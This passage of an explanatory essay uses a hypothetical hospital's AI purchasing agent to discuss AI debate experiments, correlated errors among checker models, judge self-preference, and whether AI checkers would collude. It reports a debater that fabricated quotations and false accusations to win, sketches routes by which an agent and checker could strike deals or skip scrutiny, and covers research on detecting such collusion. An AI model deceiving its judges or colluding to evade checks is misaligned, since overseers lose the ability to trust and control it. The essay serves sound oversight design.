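In one version, the researchers instructed Bob to confirm correct solutions but rewarded him only for votes against Alice, so he largely stopped confirming them. When they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question, and the judge often believed him. When Alice was allowed a rebuttal, accuracy under the weakened judge rose nearly to the level the ordinary judge had achieved without one.

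Kenton and colleagues also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. At first she obeyed, and once wrote in her visible solution that she was supposed to be wrong. Training soon overrode the instruction, both with and without a critic, because correct solutions won more votes. The researchers call this a mild test, since an instruction is easier to remove than a tendency acquired in earlier training.

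Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect when a question has no answer independent of people's opinions, such as how much alarm reliability a hospital should give up for a third off the price. A disputed step in mathematics, by contrast, is usually right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of it.

### What a safety claim would need

In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched how developers might use debate in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers would train the system through debate until it is honest. As Elasky and colleagues summarise it, the argument depends on debate providing a reward that developers can trust, and on further assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments.

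The reward is trustworthy only if the judge usually rules for the truth, including on the kinds of question the system will face in use. Elasky and colleagues found gains on programming and logic problems, where a program could confirm the answer. In Carro and colleagues' study, human judges were much closer to chance on the kind of unfamiliar subject for which people would want debate.

Convergence means that training must arrive at honest play and stay there. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both debaters become honest and, without practice, lose the ability to expose lies, so that one can start lying again and win. Kenton and colleagues looked for such cycles by matching Alice and Bob against earlier and later versions of each other. Win rates were fairly stable after about 40% of training, with no clear cycles. That is reassuring about cycles, although Bob had settled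 into a style that included nitpicking.

The agent needs to explore during training because training can only penalise what it tries. If it never falsely argues during training that a missing alarm record is a clerical error, no opponent exposes that lie and no judge marks it down, so the agent could still use it later. Developers would need evidence that training had covered the important ways of being dishonest, which is difficult to get if they can't list them.

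Prover-estimator debate is the best available answer to obfuscated arguments, but it relies on true claims having stable arguments. Someone would have to show that true answers to the hospital's questions have such arguments.

Even then, the argument would apply only to the system as it was at the end of training. The hospital would also need reason to think that the system stays honest in daily use, and to be able to tolerate some errors. A system that answers honestly 99% of the time gives 100 dishonest answers in 10,000, which may be acceptable for glove orders but not for pump settings.

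### Honest answers and independent action

Debate most directly moderates what a system claims in answer to a question, which could be very valuable. Barnes and Christiano argue that if a model recommends a plan because it predicts certain consequences, and reports those predictions honestly, its supervisors can foresee any harm and train it not to make such plans. A hospital that could get a truthful answer to "What will happen to patients if we buy make A?" would be much safer than one that couldn't.

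But the agent can answer truthfully and still prefer the cheap pump. It could honestly say "Make B has the better alarm, and make A costs a third less" whichever one it wanted. The debate also covers only what someone asks about. If the question is about alarms, the agent can win honestly and then cancel a maintenance contract that nobody thought to mention.

Debate can cover actions as well as answers. Irving and colleagues suggest holding one debate for each action during training and having a model that predicts the human judge's verdicts decide most of them. An agent trained this way would learn to propose orders that survive criticism. Once the agent was in use, the developers would stop the debates to save time, and its conduct would depend on what it had learned from them. As with other kinds of training, a good record wouldn't show whether the agent had come to care about patients.

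The model that Kenton and colleagues trained is a small example of how narrowly training can shape behaviour. It played both Alice and Bob, using the same weights. With the weakened judge, it learned to solve problems more accurately when rewarded for being right, but it also learned to fabricate quotations when rewarded for making someone else look wrong.

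## Why two systems may fail on the same cases

Votes, training, reviews and debates all rely on the second system detecting what the first one missed. The hospital's partner can be competent and not deceptive but still add little safety, because it helps only to the extent that it makes its errors on different cases.

### What correlation costs

Suppose the purchasing agent screens its own orders and misses 10% of the unsafe ones, and the checker also misses 10%. If their misses have nothing to do with each other, an unsafe order gets past both 10% of 10% of the time, or 1%. In general, when two systems each miss a share p of problems, the share that both miss is:

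p² + r · p(1 − p)

Here r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when a miss by one system makes a miss by the other no more or less likely, and 1 when they miss exactly the same problems. For 1,000 unsafe orders and p = 10%, the formula gives:

| r | Both miss | Only one misses | Both catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 180 | 810 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 90 | 855 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 900 |

The hospital bought the checker to catch unsafe orders that the agent misses. When r is 1, it catches none of them. When r is 0.5, it catches only 45% of them, even though it catches 90% of unsafe orders overall. As a result, 5.5% of unsafe orders get through, over five times as many as the hospital would expect from multiplying the two miss rates.

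The systems also disagree less as r rises, so in daily use staff see fewer conflicts from a pair with many shared blind spots than from a pair with few. Staff don't find out about the 55 orders that both systems missed until something goes wrong on a ward.

Correlation matters more when the systems are better. If each system misses only 1% of unsafe orders, one unsafe order in 10,000 gets past both when r is 0, but about 50 in 10,000 do when r is 0.5. Correlation can be slightly negative. Two systems that each miss 10% and never miss the same order have an r of about −0.11, so a second system that tends to catch what the first misses could in principle do better than an independent one.

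### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and a computer takes the majority's answer. The idea came from hardware, where spare parts work well because parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that software doesn't automatically get the same benefit, because its faults are in the design. Two pumps of the same make are unlikely to wear out on the same day, but if their alarm is badly designed, both have that fault from the start.

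Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, gave one specification to 27 students, nine at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California. Each student wrote a program that decided from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter the same faults out of every program. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

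Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one of the California programs failed on all of them, when less than one shared failure would be expected by chance.

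About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, a program can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. They do if the angle is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

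Shared difficulty is enough to make two systems' failures correlate, even if the systems have nothing else in common. Suppose four in five unsafe pump orders are easy, and both of the hospital's systems always catch them. The rest are hard, and each system independently misses a random half of them. Each system then misses 10% of all unsafe orders. A quarter of the hard orders, or 5% of all unsafe orders, are missed by both systems, so r is 0.44.

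Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalising from their result because it came from one fairly short program and most of the students had little professional experience. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, which doesn't rule out its being useful.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They had 23 models each write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entrance test. At least two of these failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was again geometric. When the task was to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs measured the circle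 that passes through all three points, but a long, flat triangle fits inside a much smaller circle. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by agents from different companies.

Majority voting reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 for single programs to 131 across all possible trios. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and two good programs can easily outvote a bad one. The worst trios still failed 419 times, because at least two of their three programs failed on the same inputs.

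### How alike are language models' mistakes?

A checker can be wrong and still be useful. If the agent sets a pump to 50 millilitres an hour and the checker wrongly calculates 60, the two numbers differ and someone reviews the order. An incorrect order goes through unnoticed only if both systems calculate the same wrong number.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement reflects the questions, since certain wrong options are more tempting than others. But the paper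 also found that two models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company, and when both were more accurate.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a more refined measure, which they call CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is how often two models would give the same answer if each picked an option according to the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time on questions with four options. If they were unrelated, both would be right 49% of the time and would share a wrong answer another 3% of the time, so chance agreement is 52%. If they agree 76% of the time, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or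 0.5. Without the correction for chance, any two accurate models would look alike because both are usually right.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group that came from other developers. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups, and question difficulty explained little of the increase. They also found that stronger models gained more from training on a weaker model's labels on tasks where the two had made different mistakes, so an agent may also learn less from a partner that is similar to it.

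A study of programming suggests the opposite. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. The stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, perhaps because the stronger models avoided simple errors that weaker ones shared. The two findings may be compatible, because Goel and colleagues compared strong models with each other, whereas the programming study included many weak ones. Even in the programming study, failures coincided far more often than chance would predict. They coincided even more on edge cases, such as the largest input a program has to accept, and a hospital would probably want a second opinion most on its own edge cases.

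*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports error correlations for more recent models, which can be used directly in the formula for two systems. Among 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average correlation was 0.46 on a mixed set of tests and 0.38 on a harder one. At those correlations, two systems that each miss 10% of problems would both miss 5.2% or 4.4% of them, respectively. Adding a second system would therefore roughly halve the misses, whereas one with independent errors would cut them by 90%.

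All these tests have known right answers, so the figures measure knowledge and reasoning. Two models could make different mistakes on exam questions and still undervalue alarms to the same degree.

### Why larger panels add little

If one partner shares too many of the agent's mistakes, the hospital might try adding several more. For a panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

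n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. If the correlation stayed the same, a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent judges. On 5.1% of the items, all nine judges were wrong.

An average correlation between pairs can also fail to show how often a whole panel fails at once. Suppose three systems each miss 100 of 1,000 problems, and each pair shares ten misses, as independence would predict. All three might share just one miss, the number expected under full independence, or all ten. The pairwise correlations are zero in both cases. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, Chen found that 67 models all failed on the same 17, or about 5%, while the rate predicted from pairwise correlations was a little over 2%. Because 17 is a small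 number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

### Judges that favour their own work

A checker may also be too lenient towards another model's work because it resembles its own. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own outputs, or those of similar models, too favourably. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) traces research on self-preference to 2023.

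Self-preference is hard to measure, because a model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, addresses this by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the ranks outside judges give the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than the outside judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so a hospital wouldn't gain much by hiding the names. Models may favour familiar work even when it is unnamed. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that connects self-preference with how predictable a judge finds the text.

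Using a different model as the judge prevents it from favouring its own answers, but Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. Nine judges marked written answers without seeing the correct ones. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a much smaller Qwen model as right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B as right 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

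This can happen without favouritism. Kim and colleagues explain that a judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. In their tests, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models because they marked some right answers as wrong. At the hospital, a checker more capable than the agent could therefore still overrate it, while a less capable one would raise more false alarms.

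### Where the shared mistakes come from

Sharing a base model is the most obvious cause, since both models start from the same weights. Kim and colleagues found that a Llama model for text and images chose the same wrong option as a related text-only model 97% of the time when both were wrong. Subliminal learning, too, works mainly between models with a common base. But a buyer can't always tell which models are related, so a hospital could buy from two companies and still get two very similar models. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were directly related.

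Models with different bases may still have learned from much of the same public text. If hundreds of websites repeat a false claim about make A's alarm, every developer's model may learn it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested fifteen models on rough numerical estimates and found that their errors correlated at about 0.65, with no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families. Shared training text would produce this pattern, although the paper notes that quirks in the questions could too. Errors in the answer key accounted for little of the effect.

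Similar training methods may matter more for values, because developers try to instil values mainly in post-training. If two companies both reward answers that raters like, both may end up with models that accept a fluent justification for a bad pump. Goel and colleagues found that the rise in similarity was stronger among models with instruction tuning, a kind of post-training that uses examples of instructions and good responses. The evidence is only suggestive. They say researchers would need a way to make models less alike without making them worse in order to show that similarity causes the problems they found.

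Two systems can also fail together because they read the same misleading record. Suppose the supplier's file on make A contains a test certificate that belongs to a different pump. The agent, the checker and a careful pharmacist all read the file and approve the order, though none has reasoned badly. If 3% of unsafe orders come with such a file, ten otherwise perfect checkers will still miss that 3%. METR's AI reviewer had a related problem when it adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

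The measured correlations mostly leave out failures caused by inaccurate input, because a good test gives every model an accurate question. In actual use, a checker often reads a file that the agent has put together, so an error in the file could mislead both. Their misses could then be more correlated than any test suggests.

### Which remedies remove which causes

The hospital could choose a partner from a different developer, give it different evidence, or add a check that doesn't use AI. Each removes only some causes of shared failure.

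| Cause | Different developer | Different evidence | Non-AI check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same base model | Usually removes it | Leaves it | Removes it |
| Similar training data | Reduces it somewhat | Corrects beliefs that the evidence contradicts | Removes it |
| Similar training methods | Reduces it somewhat | Leaves it | Removes it |
| Same misleading record | Leaves it | Removes it if the new source is independent | Removes it only if the check looks beyond the record |

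Using a model from a different developer reduces shared failures only modestly. On Chen's mixed tests, the average correlation between models' errors was 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different ones. For two systems that each miss 10% of cases, switching developer would cut the share of cases both miss from about 5.8% to 5.1%. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found a larger gap among models that interpret images, with correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. At the same 10% miss rate, switching family would cut the share from about 7% to 5.8%.

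In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, a vote among three programs from the same model achieved 27% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. Mixing models raised this to 44%, but varying the prompts made almost no difference. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that judges still shared errors when the model family or prompt style changed. The hospital therefore shouldn't expect much from a second copy of the agent told to be strict.

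Some pairs do much better than others. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, captured 59% of the possible gain. So the hospital would do better to test candidate partners than to choose one by company name. It could plant unsafe orders among ordinary ones and count how many both the agent and each candidate miss. This works less well for very reliable systems. If each system misses 1% of 1,000 planted orders, it misses only about ten, too few to estimate r well. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must be extremely reliable.

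How the hospital handles a disagreement also matters. On the questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions. When only one model is right, a majority vote discards its objection. A veto would keep it, but would also raise more false alarms. Knight and Leveson describe a kind of veto that Swedish State Railways used for signals in the Gothenburg area, where two programs ran side by side and the lights turned red if their results differed.

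The checker can avoid being misled by the certificate by using different evidence, such as alarm records from the hospital's own repair log instead of the supplier's file. Different evidence can also correct a false belief from training, and the Colombian study recommends giving models reliable sources over seeking consensus among the models. But the sources have to be independent. If the repair log's entries are copied from the supplier, they will contain the same mistake. Even with an accurate log, two systems that both give alarms too little weight could still approve the pump.

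A non-AI check removes more of the causes of shared failure but can answer fewer questions. One example is a proof checker, a conventional program that confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from fixed rules. It shares no training data or base model with the agent, and persuasive wording can't change its result. It might check a proof that a drug pump's software never delivers more than a set dose per hour. But people have to choose the dose limit and state it formally. If they use the adult limit and the pump goes to a children's ward, it could give a child a dangerous dose even though the proof is valid.

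A technician can also clamp the tube on a sample pump and see whether the alarm sounds. This needs no AI and produces evidence that wasn't already on file, but it tests only the fault the technician thought of.

People are another source of variety. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It puts the usual range among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. On this evidence, a second person adds more to a first person's judgement than a second model adds to a first model's. The comparison doesn't show how often a person and a model make the same mistakes, and people can share mistakes too, as Knight and Leveson's students did.

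No proof or clamp test can settle how much a reliable alarm is worth. If both systems undervalue alarms, they may buy make A despite its failed clamp test because it costs a third less. As with bargaining, the hospital would need a rule that neither system can override, such as refusing any pump that fails the test.

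## Whether systems set to check each other would collude

So far, the hospital's two systems have failed together only by accident, but they could also collude. A checker from another company, with its own evidence, may detect the bad pump order and still approve it in return for something.

That would be collusion, meaning cooperation between AI systems that keeps one from checking the other as people intended. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a 2026 online post, argues that the word has no neutral definition. When a checker reports an agent to a person, the agent could equally complain that the checker and the person had colluded against it. Some readers replied that collusion is a secret agreement, but an agent and a checker could cooperate openly and the hospital would still end up with the same bad pump. The post also distinguishes the ability to collude from the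 tendency to do so. Developers now train agents to coordinate on large coding tasks, so the ability will probably grow whether or not the tendency does.

### The sceptics' argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects AI systems set to check each other to collude once they are capable enough. In 2022 he imagined 20 superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any person), all with different goals. He thought they would obviously cooperate with each other but not with people.

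He made the same argument about two AIs. One designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. The other checks the designs and secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify this commitment, it approves them.

The argument that the systems would collude depends on three premises. The systems must gain more by cooperating than by exposing each other. They must be able to find this out and trust each other to keep to the deal. And people must be unable to join the deal or prevent it.

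Collusion could also happen on a smaller scale, at the hospital. The agent still aims to buy cheap pumps. Suppose the checker's developers rewarded it for working quickly, so it tries to keep its queue short. The agent can then write orders that are quick to approve, and the checker can avoid looking at them too closely.

### What each system stands to gain

A deal is worth making only if both sides can gain from it. In a constant-sum game they can't, because the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome, so whatever one gains the other loses. In chess, for example, the players share one point whether somebody wins or they draw. A zero-sum game is a constant-sum game in which the total is zero.

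Yudkowsky discussed collusion online with Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, and their readers disagreed about whether rival AIs would be in this position. One reader argued that two AIs that each want to remake the universe in their own way must be, because only one can have it. Another replied that there is a third outcome:

| Outcome | First AI | Second AI | Total |
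|---|---|---|---|
| The first AI gets the universe | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The second AI gets the universe | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither does, because people shut both down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals differ, so the game isn't constant-sum. If the two AIs defeat people together and then toss a coin for the universe, each can expect 0.5, which is better than the 0 it would get from a shutdown. To make the game constant-sum, each AI would have to hate the other's victory as much as it valued its own, so that the payoffs were 1 and −1. The coin toss would then also be worth 0 to each, and they would have no reason to cooperate.

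The first reader answered that the last row hardly matters, because a conflict of this kind always ends with one winner. That might be true if people had already lost control. But a plan to have one AI check another normally assumes that people can still switch both systems off, and in that case the last row matters a great deal.

Two systems with completely different goals can therefore still gain from a deal. The trade is so easy because the hospital's agent has no goals about queues and its checker has none about prices. In the earlier bargaining example, the alarms got nothing for the same reason.

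Developers could try to make the systems' goals exactly opposed. Yudkowsky accepted that this might give at least one of them a reason to betray the other, but thought it would take far more control over a model's goals than current training provides. Opposing their rewards is easier. Debate does this, and one online proposal would do it for critics by giving each a share of the reward equal to its share of all the flaws found. If two critics report ten flaws each, both get half. If they secretly agree to report only one each, they still get half, so they gain nothing. Either could then break the agreement by reporting a second flaw and get two-thirds.

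But this holds only if the critics care about nothing except the reward. If they would rather avoid the work of searching, they both benefit from the agreement to report one flaw each. They would also both benefit from tampering with the scoring so that each got full marks. Paul Christiano, who helped propose debate, discusses such "nearly opposed goals" in Arbital's *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015), which defends using several AIs with different objectives. He acknowledges that the systems might both benefit from changing the set-up, but expects such opportunities to be hard to find. Zero-sum rewards, including those in designs that train models to oppose each other, therefore reduce the gains from collusion but do not eliminate them.

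### Whether they could rely on each other

Even if a deal benefits both systems, each may do better by breaking it. Suppose each can stay silent about the other's misconduct or report it. If both stay silent, each gets R = 3. If only one reports, it gets T = 5 and the other gets 0. If both report, each gets P = 1. In a single encounter, each system scores higher by reporting, whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so the deal collapses.

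Repeated encounters can rescue it. Let δ be the weight a system gives to the next encounter compared with this one. It combines how much the system cares about later payoffs with how likely another encounter is. Suppose also that after one report, the two never trust each other again. Permanent silence is worth R/(1 − δ), while reporting now is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Silence is at least as good when:

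δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs, the threshold is 0.5. If the hospital raises the reward so that reporting alone pays 9, the threshold rises to 0.75. This would break up a pair with δ = 0.6, but breaking up a pair with δ = 0.9 would require reporting alone to pay more than 21.

Passing the threshold makes silence possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each system expects the other to report, both will go on reporting, however much they value the future. To collude, they also need some way to settle on silence.

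Christiano's essay illustrates how many ways there might be for agents to collude. Each day, two agents can each try to steal a cookie, which is worth 1. An agent that stops the other's theft gains 1, and the thief loses 2, so it seems that neither will steal. But if each can commit to stopping the other only if the other stops it, both will steal. If the designers rule out commitments, repeated encounters can produce the same result, and with these payoffs the threshold is again 0.5. If the designers then allow only one encounter, the agents might still coordinate by communicating or by examining each other's reasoning. The designers have to block every route to collusion, since any one is enough for the agents.

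Christiano nevertheless doubted that collusion was inevitable, because standard training methods adjust a model to do better on the case in front of it. A model that gives up reward now to influence its partner later scores worse on the current case, so training discourages this. The mathematical guarantee he cites covers only problems simpler than training a modern neural network, and he agreed that people shouldn't rely on combining agents with conflicting long-term goals. His reasoning is more reassuring about a checker trained to assess one order at a time than about an agent trained to manage purchasing over many months.

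In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler recommends removing the repetition by using fixed models that treat each problem as a single decision, with no knowledge of earlier ones. A reader of *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, an online essay on the sceptics' side, gives the example of a system that evaluates a treatment plan for an intensive-care patient, loses all memory of it, and milliseconds later is assessing whether a building is stable.

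An agent that forgets everything can't punish a checker for last week's report, so the threat that kept them both silent disappears. But if both systems have goals that extend beyond a single order, each may still stay silent to help later copies of itself. Having no memory would also make the checker less useful to the hospital, because in June it couldn't connect the agent's recommendation of make A with the agent's cancellation of make B's maintenance contract in March.

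Sceptics think superintelligences could trust each other even if they interacted only once. The online essay compares them to two criminals who know each other so well that, questioned separately, they invent the same alibi. It argues that reasoners become more alike as they improve, because there is a best way to pursue any goal in a given situation. Each could then infer that if it cooperated, the other would too. Or they could read each other's code, build a successor that pursued a weighted mix of their values, and hand everything over to it.

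To collude, two systems must do more than predict each other. Each system's choice must also depend on what it expects the other to do, and both must know this. Chess masters, for example, can often predict each other's moves and still play to win. The conditions for collusion are most plausible for copies of the same model. One reader told Drexler that nobody knows how to make a model treat its copy as a stranger. In reply, Drexler proposed counting copies as a single source of information where necessary and giving roles such as critic or auditor to different systems.

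For models that aren't copies, the claim is speculation about systems far more capable than today's. Yudkowsky says his staples-and-paperclips deal excludes AIs of human-level intelligence because they couldn't verify the commitment. The hospital's agent and checker would have to rely on repeated interaction or on something cruder, such as the checker noticing that the agent's orders are always quick to approve.

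### Many narrow systems instead of two

Drexler's main objection is that "the AIs" needn't form a single party. He would divide a large task among many systems. Some would compete to propose plans, and people would choose between the plans with advice from competing critics. Specialised agents would carry out the steps, while others monitored budgets and compliance with the rules. He lists six conditions that affect how easily such systems could collude. The last column of the table applies them to the hospital.

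| Easier to collude | Harder to collude | A harder version at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many have to | Five checkers read each order |
| It works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it | Any checker can stop an order |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | They have different or opposing ones | Checkers come from several developers |
| They can communicate freely | They have few channels | Checkers see a standard form, with no messages from the agent |
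| They meet repeatedly and see each other's choices | They decide once and see little | A fresh copy reads each order |
| They all know how the arrangement works | They don't share this knowledge | No checker knows which others will read the order |

Suppose the agent offers every checker a deal, and each has a 30% chance of refusing it and reporting the bad order. With five checkers that choose independently, the chance of at least one report is 83%. If all five always make the same choice, the chance stays at 30%. So adding checkers helps only if they differ, and the evidence on correlated errors suggests that checkers from different companies may not differ much. Letting any checker stop an order also causes more false alarms.

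One reader objected that larger groups can be more dangerous, since dictators keep their inner circles small to make it easier to stop a rebel from gathering enough supporters for a coup. Drexler replied that large conspiracies are harder even among people, because somebody may defect. Both points are sound, but they apply to different cases, because a coup can succeed without everyone's support while a plot that depends on secrecy fails if one member talks. The hospital should therefore care more about whether one honest checker is enough to stop an order than about how many checkers it has.

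Other readers doubted that anyone could restrict communication between models on the internet, or keep language models trained on much the same text from knowing much the same things. Drexler answered that such cases don't refute him, because he claims only that some arrangements can prevent collusion, and one working arrangement would disprove the claim that it is inevitable. His logic is good, but the hospital would need evidence that its own arrangement works. Drexler's case rests on reasoning about design, and no experiment shows that a particular set of systems would resist collusion.

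Another commenter found Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed ensembles but agreed with Yudkowsky about unconstrained two-player games such as debate. In those games, the commenter expected the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the systems became superintelligent. That prediction counts against moderating an AI with just one partner. The hospital's original pair meets almost every condition in the table's first column. The two systems deal with each other every day, and the agent writes directly to the checker.

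The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book Yudkowsky co-wrote, is also sceptical of larger groups. Its *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* argues that extra AIs mostly make it harder to see where the whole arrangement will fail. That can happen, but some additions make a design easier to understand. For example, a standard form that removes the agent's messages to the checker leaves people fewer channels to watch.

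### Whether people can join the deal or prevent it

The essay on mutually misaligned AIs argues that people couldn't prevent a deal between two AI systems by making a better offer, because the systems would find it harder to bargain with people than with each other. People don't know how to read an AI's values from its code, so they can't tell whether it would keep a promise. The essay compares them to a tribe that tries to play two industrial nations off against each other. The nations hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe, but they understand each other better and negotiate faster, so they reach a deal that leaves the tribe out.

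A reader replied that colonial powers did fight each other. The essay's author asked how often the colonised had ended up better off for it. The reader answered that results varied greatly, that the Cherokee, for example, did much better than the Pequot, and that the choice of allies probably mattered. This history counts against the claim that the strong always unite against the weak, but a strategy that sometimes led to a less terrible outcome is a poor basis for a safety plan.

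People would have a better chance if some of the AIs partly shared their values. The reader who had argued that rival AIs were in a zero-sum game thought that, realistically, at least one of 20 systems would. One might want to preserve people but take away their pleasure, while another might want to preserve them and increase it. They would naturally compromise by preserving people and leaving their pleasure alone. This works only if the systems' errors differ in direction, and similar training may give them the same errors. When there is only one agent and one checker, a checker that cares enough about patients has no reason to accept the agent's offer, but the hospital is then relying on the checker's values rather than its rivalry with the agent.

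People also have an advantage the tribe lacked, because they build the systems and decide what each one can see. Drexler suggests restarting a system from a saved copy and varying its circumstances to see whether its answers change. Christiano suggests using other AIs to help find situations in which the systems would collude, then training the systems on those situations.

Collusion is harder to prevent because models can already exchange messages that a human reader wouldn't notice. But it may leave signs inside the models. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (September 2026) describes how researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise colluding agents from their activations, the patterns of activity inside a model as it works. They combined the results across each group of agents and tested the method on scenarios that included committee votes,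 sabotaged code reviews and a game of blackjack with two cheating teammates.

In each of four open model families, the strongest method had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on the blackjack game, although the researchers had trained it on a very different kind of interaction. An AI monitor that read only the conversation couldn't tell the crooked games from the honest ones. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to look for suspicious behaviour, it flagged every run.

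The classifiers were less reliable on the other scenarios. The researchers also built the collusion into the scenarios, so the results don't show how well the method would detect collusion that systems arrived at on their own. A hospital that uses a company's model over the internet usually can't see the model's activations, so it would depend on the developer to run the test. Still, people have some means of catching today's models colluding.

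### Paying the checker to report

Economists have studied a similar problem among people. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models an organisation with three layers. A principal owns the business or depends on the work, an agent does the work, and a supervisor stands between them. Wu's *A note on hierarchies and bureaucracies* (2010) disputes part of Tirole's analysis but describes the same layers. If the supervisor finds evidence that the agent wants to hide, the agent can bribe the supervisor to keep quiet. According to Tirole's 1985 working paper, such coalitions may considerably reduce both supervisory effort and communication within the organisation.

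The principal can respond by making an honest report worth at least as much as the largest bribe. Suppose hiding the evidence is worth b to the agent, and the supervisor receives a fraction k of the value of any bribe, because secret payments are awkward to make and use. The reward w for reporting must then satisfy:

w ≥ k · b

If b is 10 and half the value is lost, a reward of 5 is enough. The principal can also reduce k, which may be cheaper. At the hospital, k depends on how easily the agent can benefit the checker. If every order uses the same standard form, the agent can do less to make its own orders quicker to approve, so it has less to offer.

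*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a bribe that the agent pays before the supervisor has found anything, in return for not looking. The hospital's checker would make this kind of deal. It would never have to lie about an unsafe pump, because it would avoid reading far enough to find one, so an audit that looks only for false statements would miss the collusion. In the model, the principal can ignore such bribes if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. That is mildly encouraging, since an AI can read an order with little effort, but unsafe orders may take the most work to understand.

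Tirole's principal also knows what to offer the supervisor, because the supervisor is a person who wants money. It's possible that nobody knows what a misaligned checker wants. The hospital could offer it a high score for every true report, but the checker might care more about a short queue.

### Borrowing from the law on cartels

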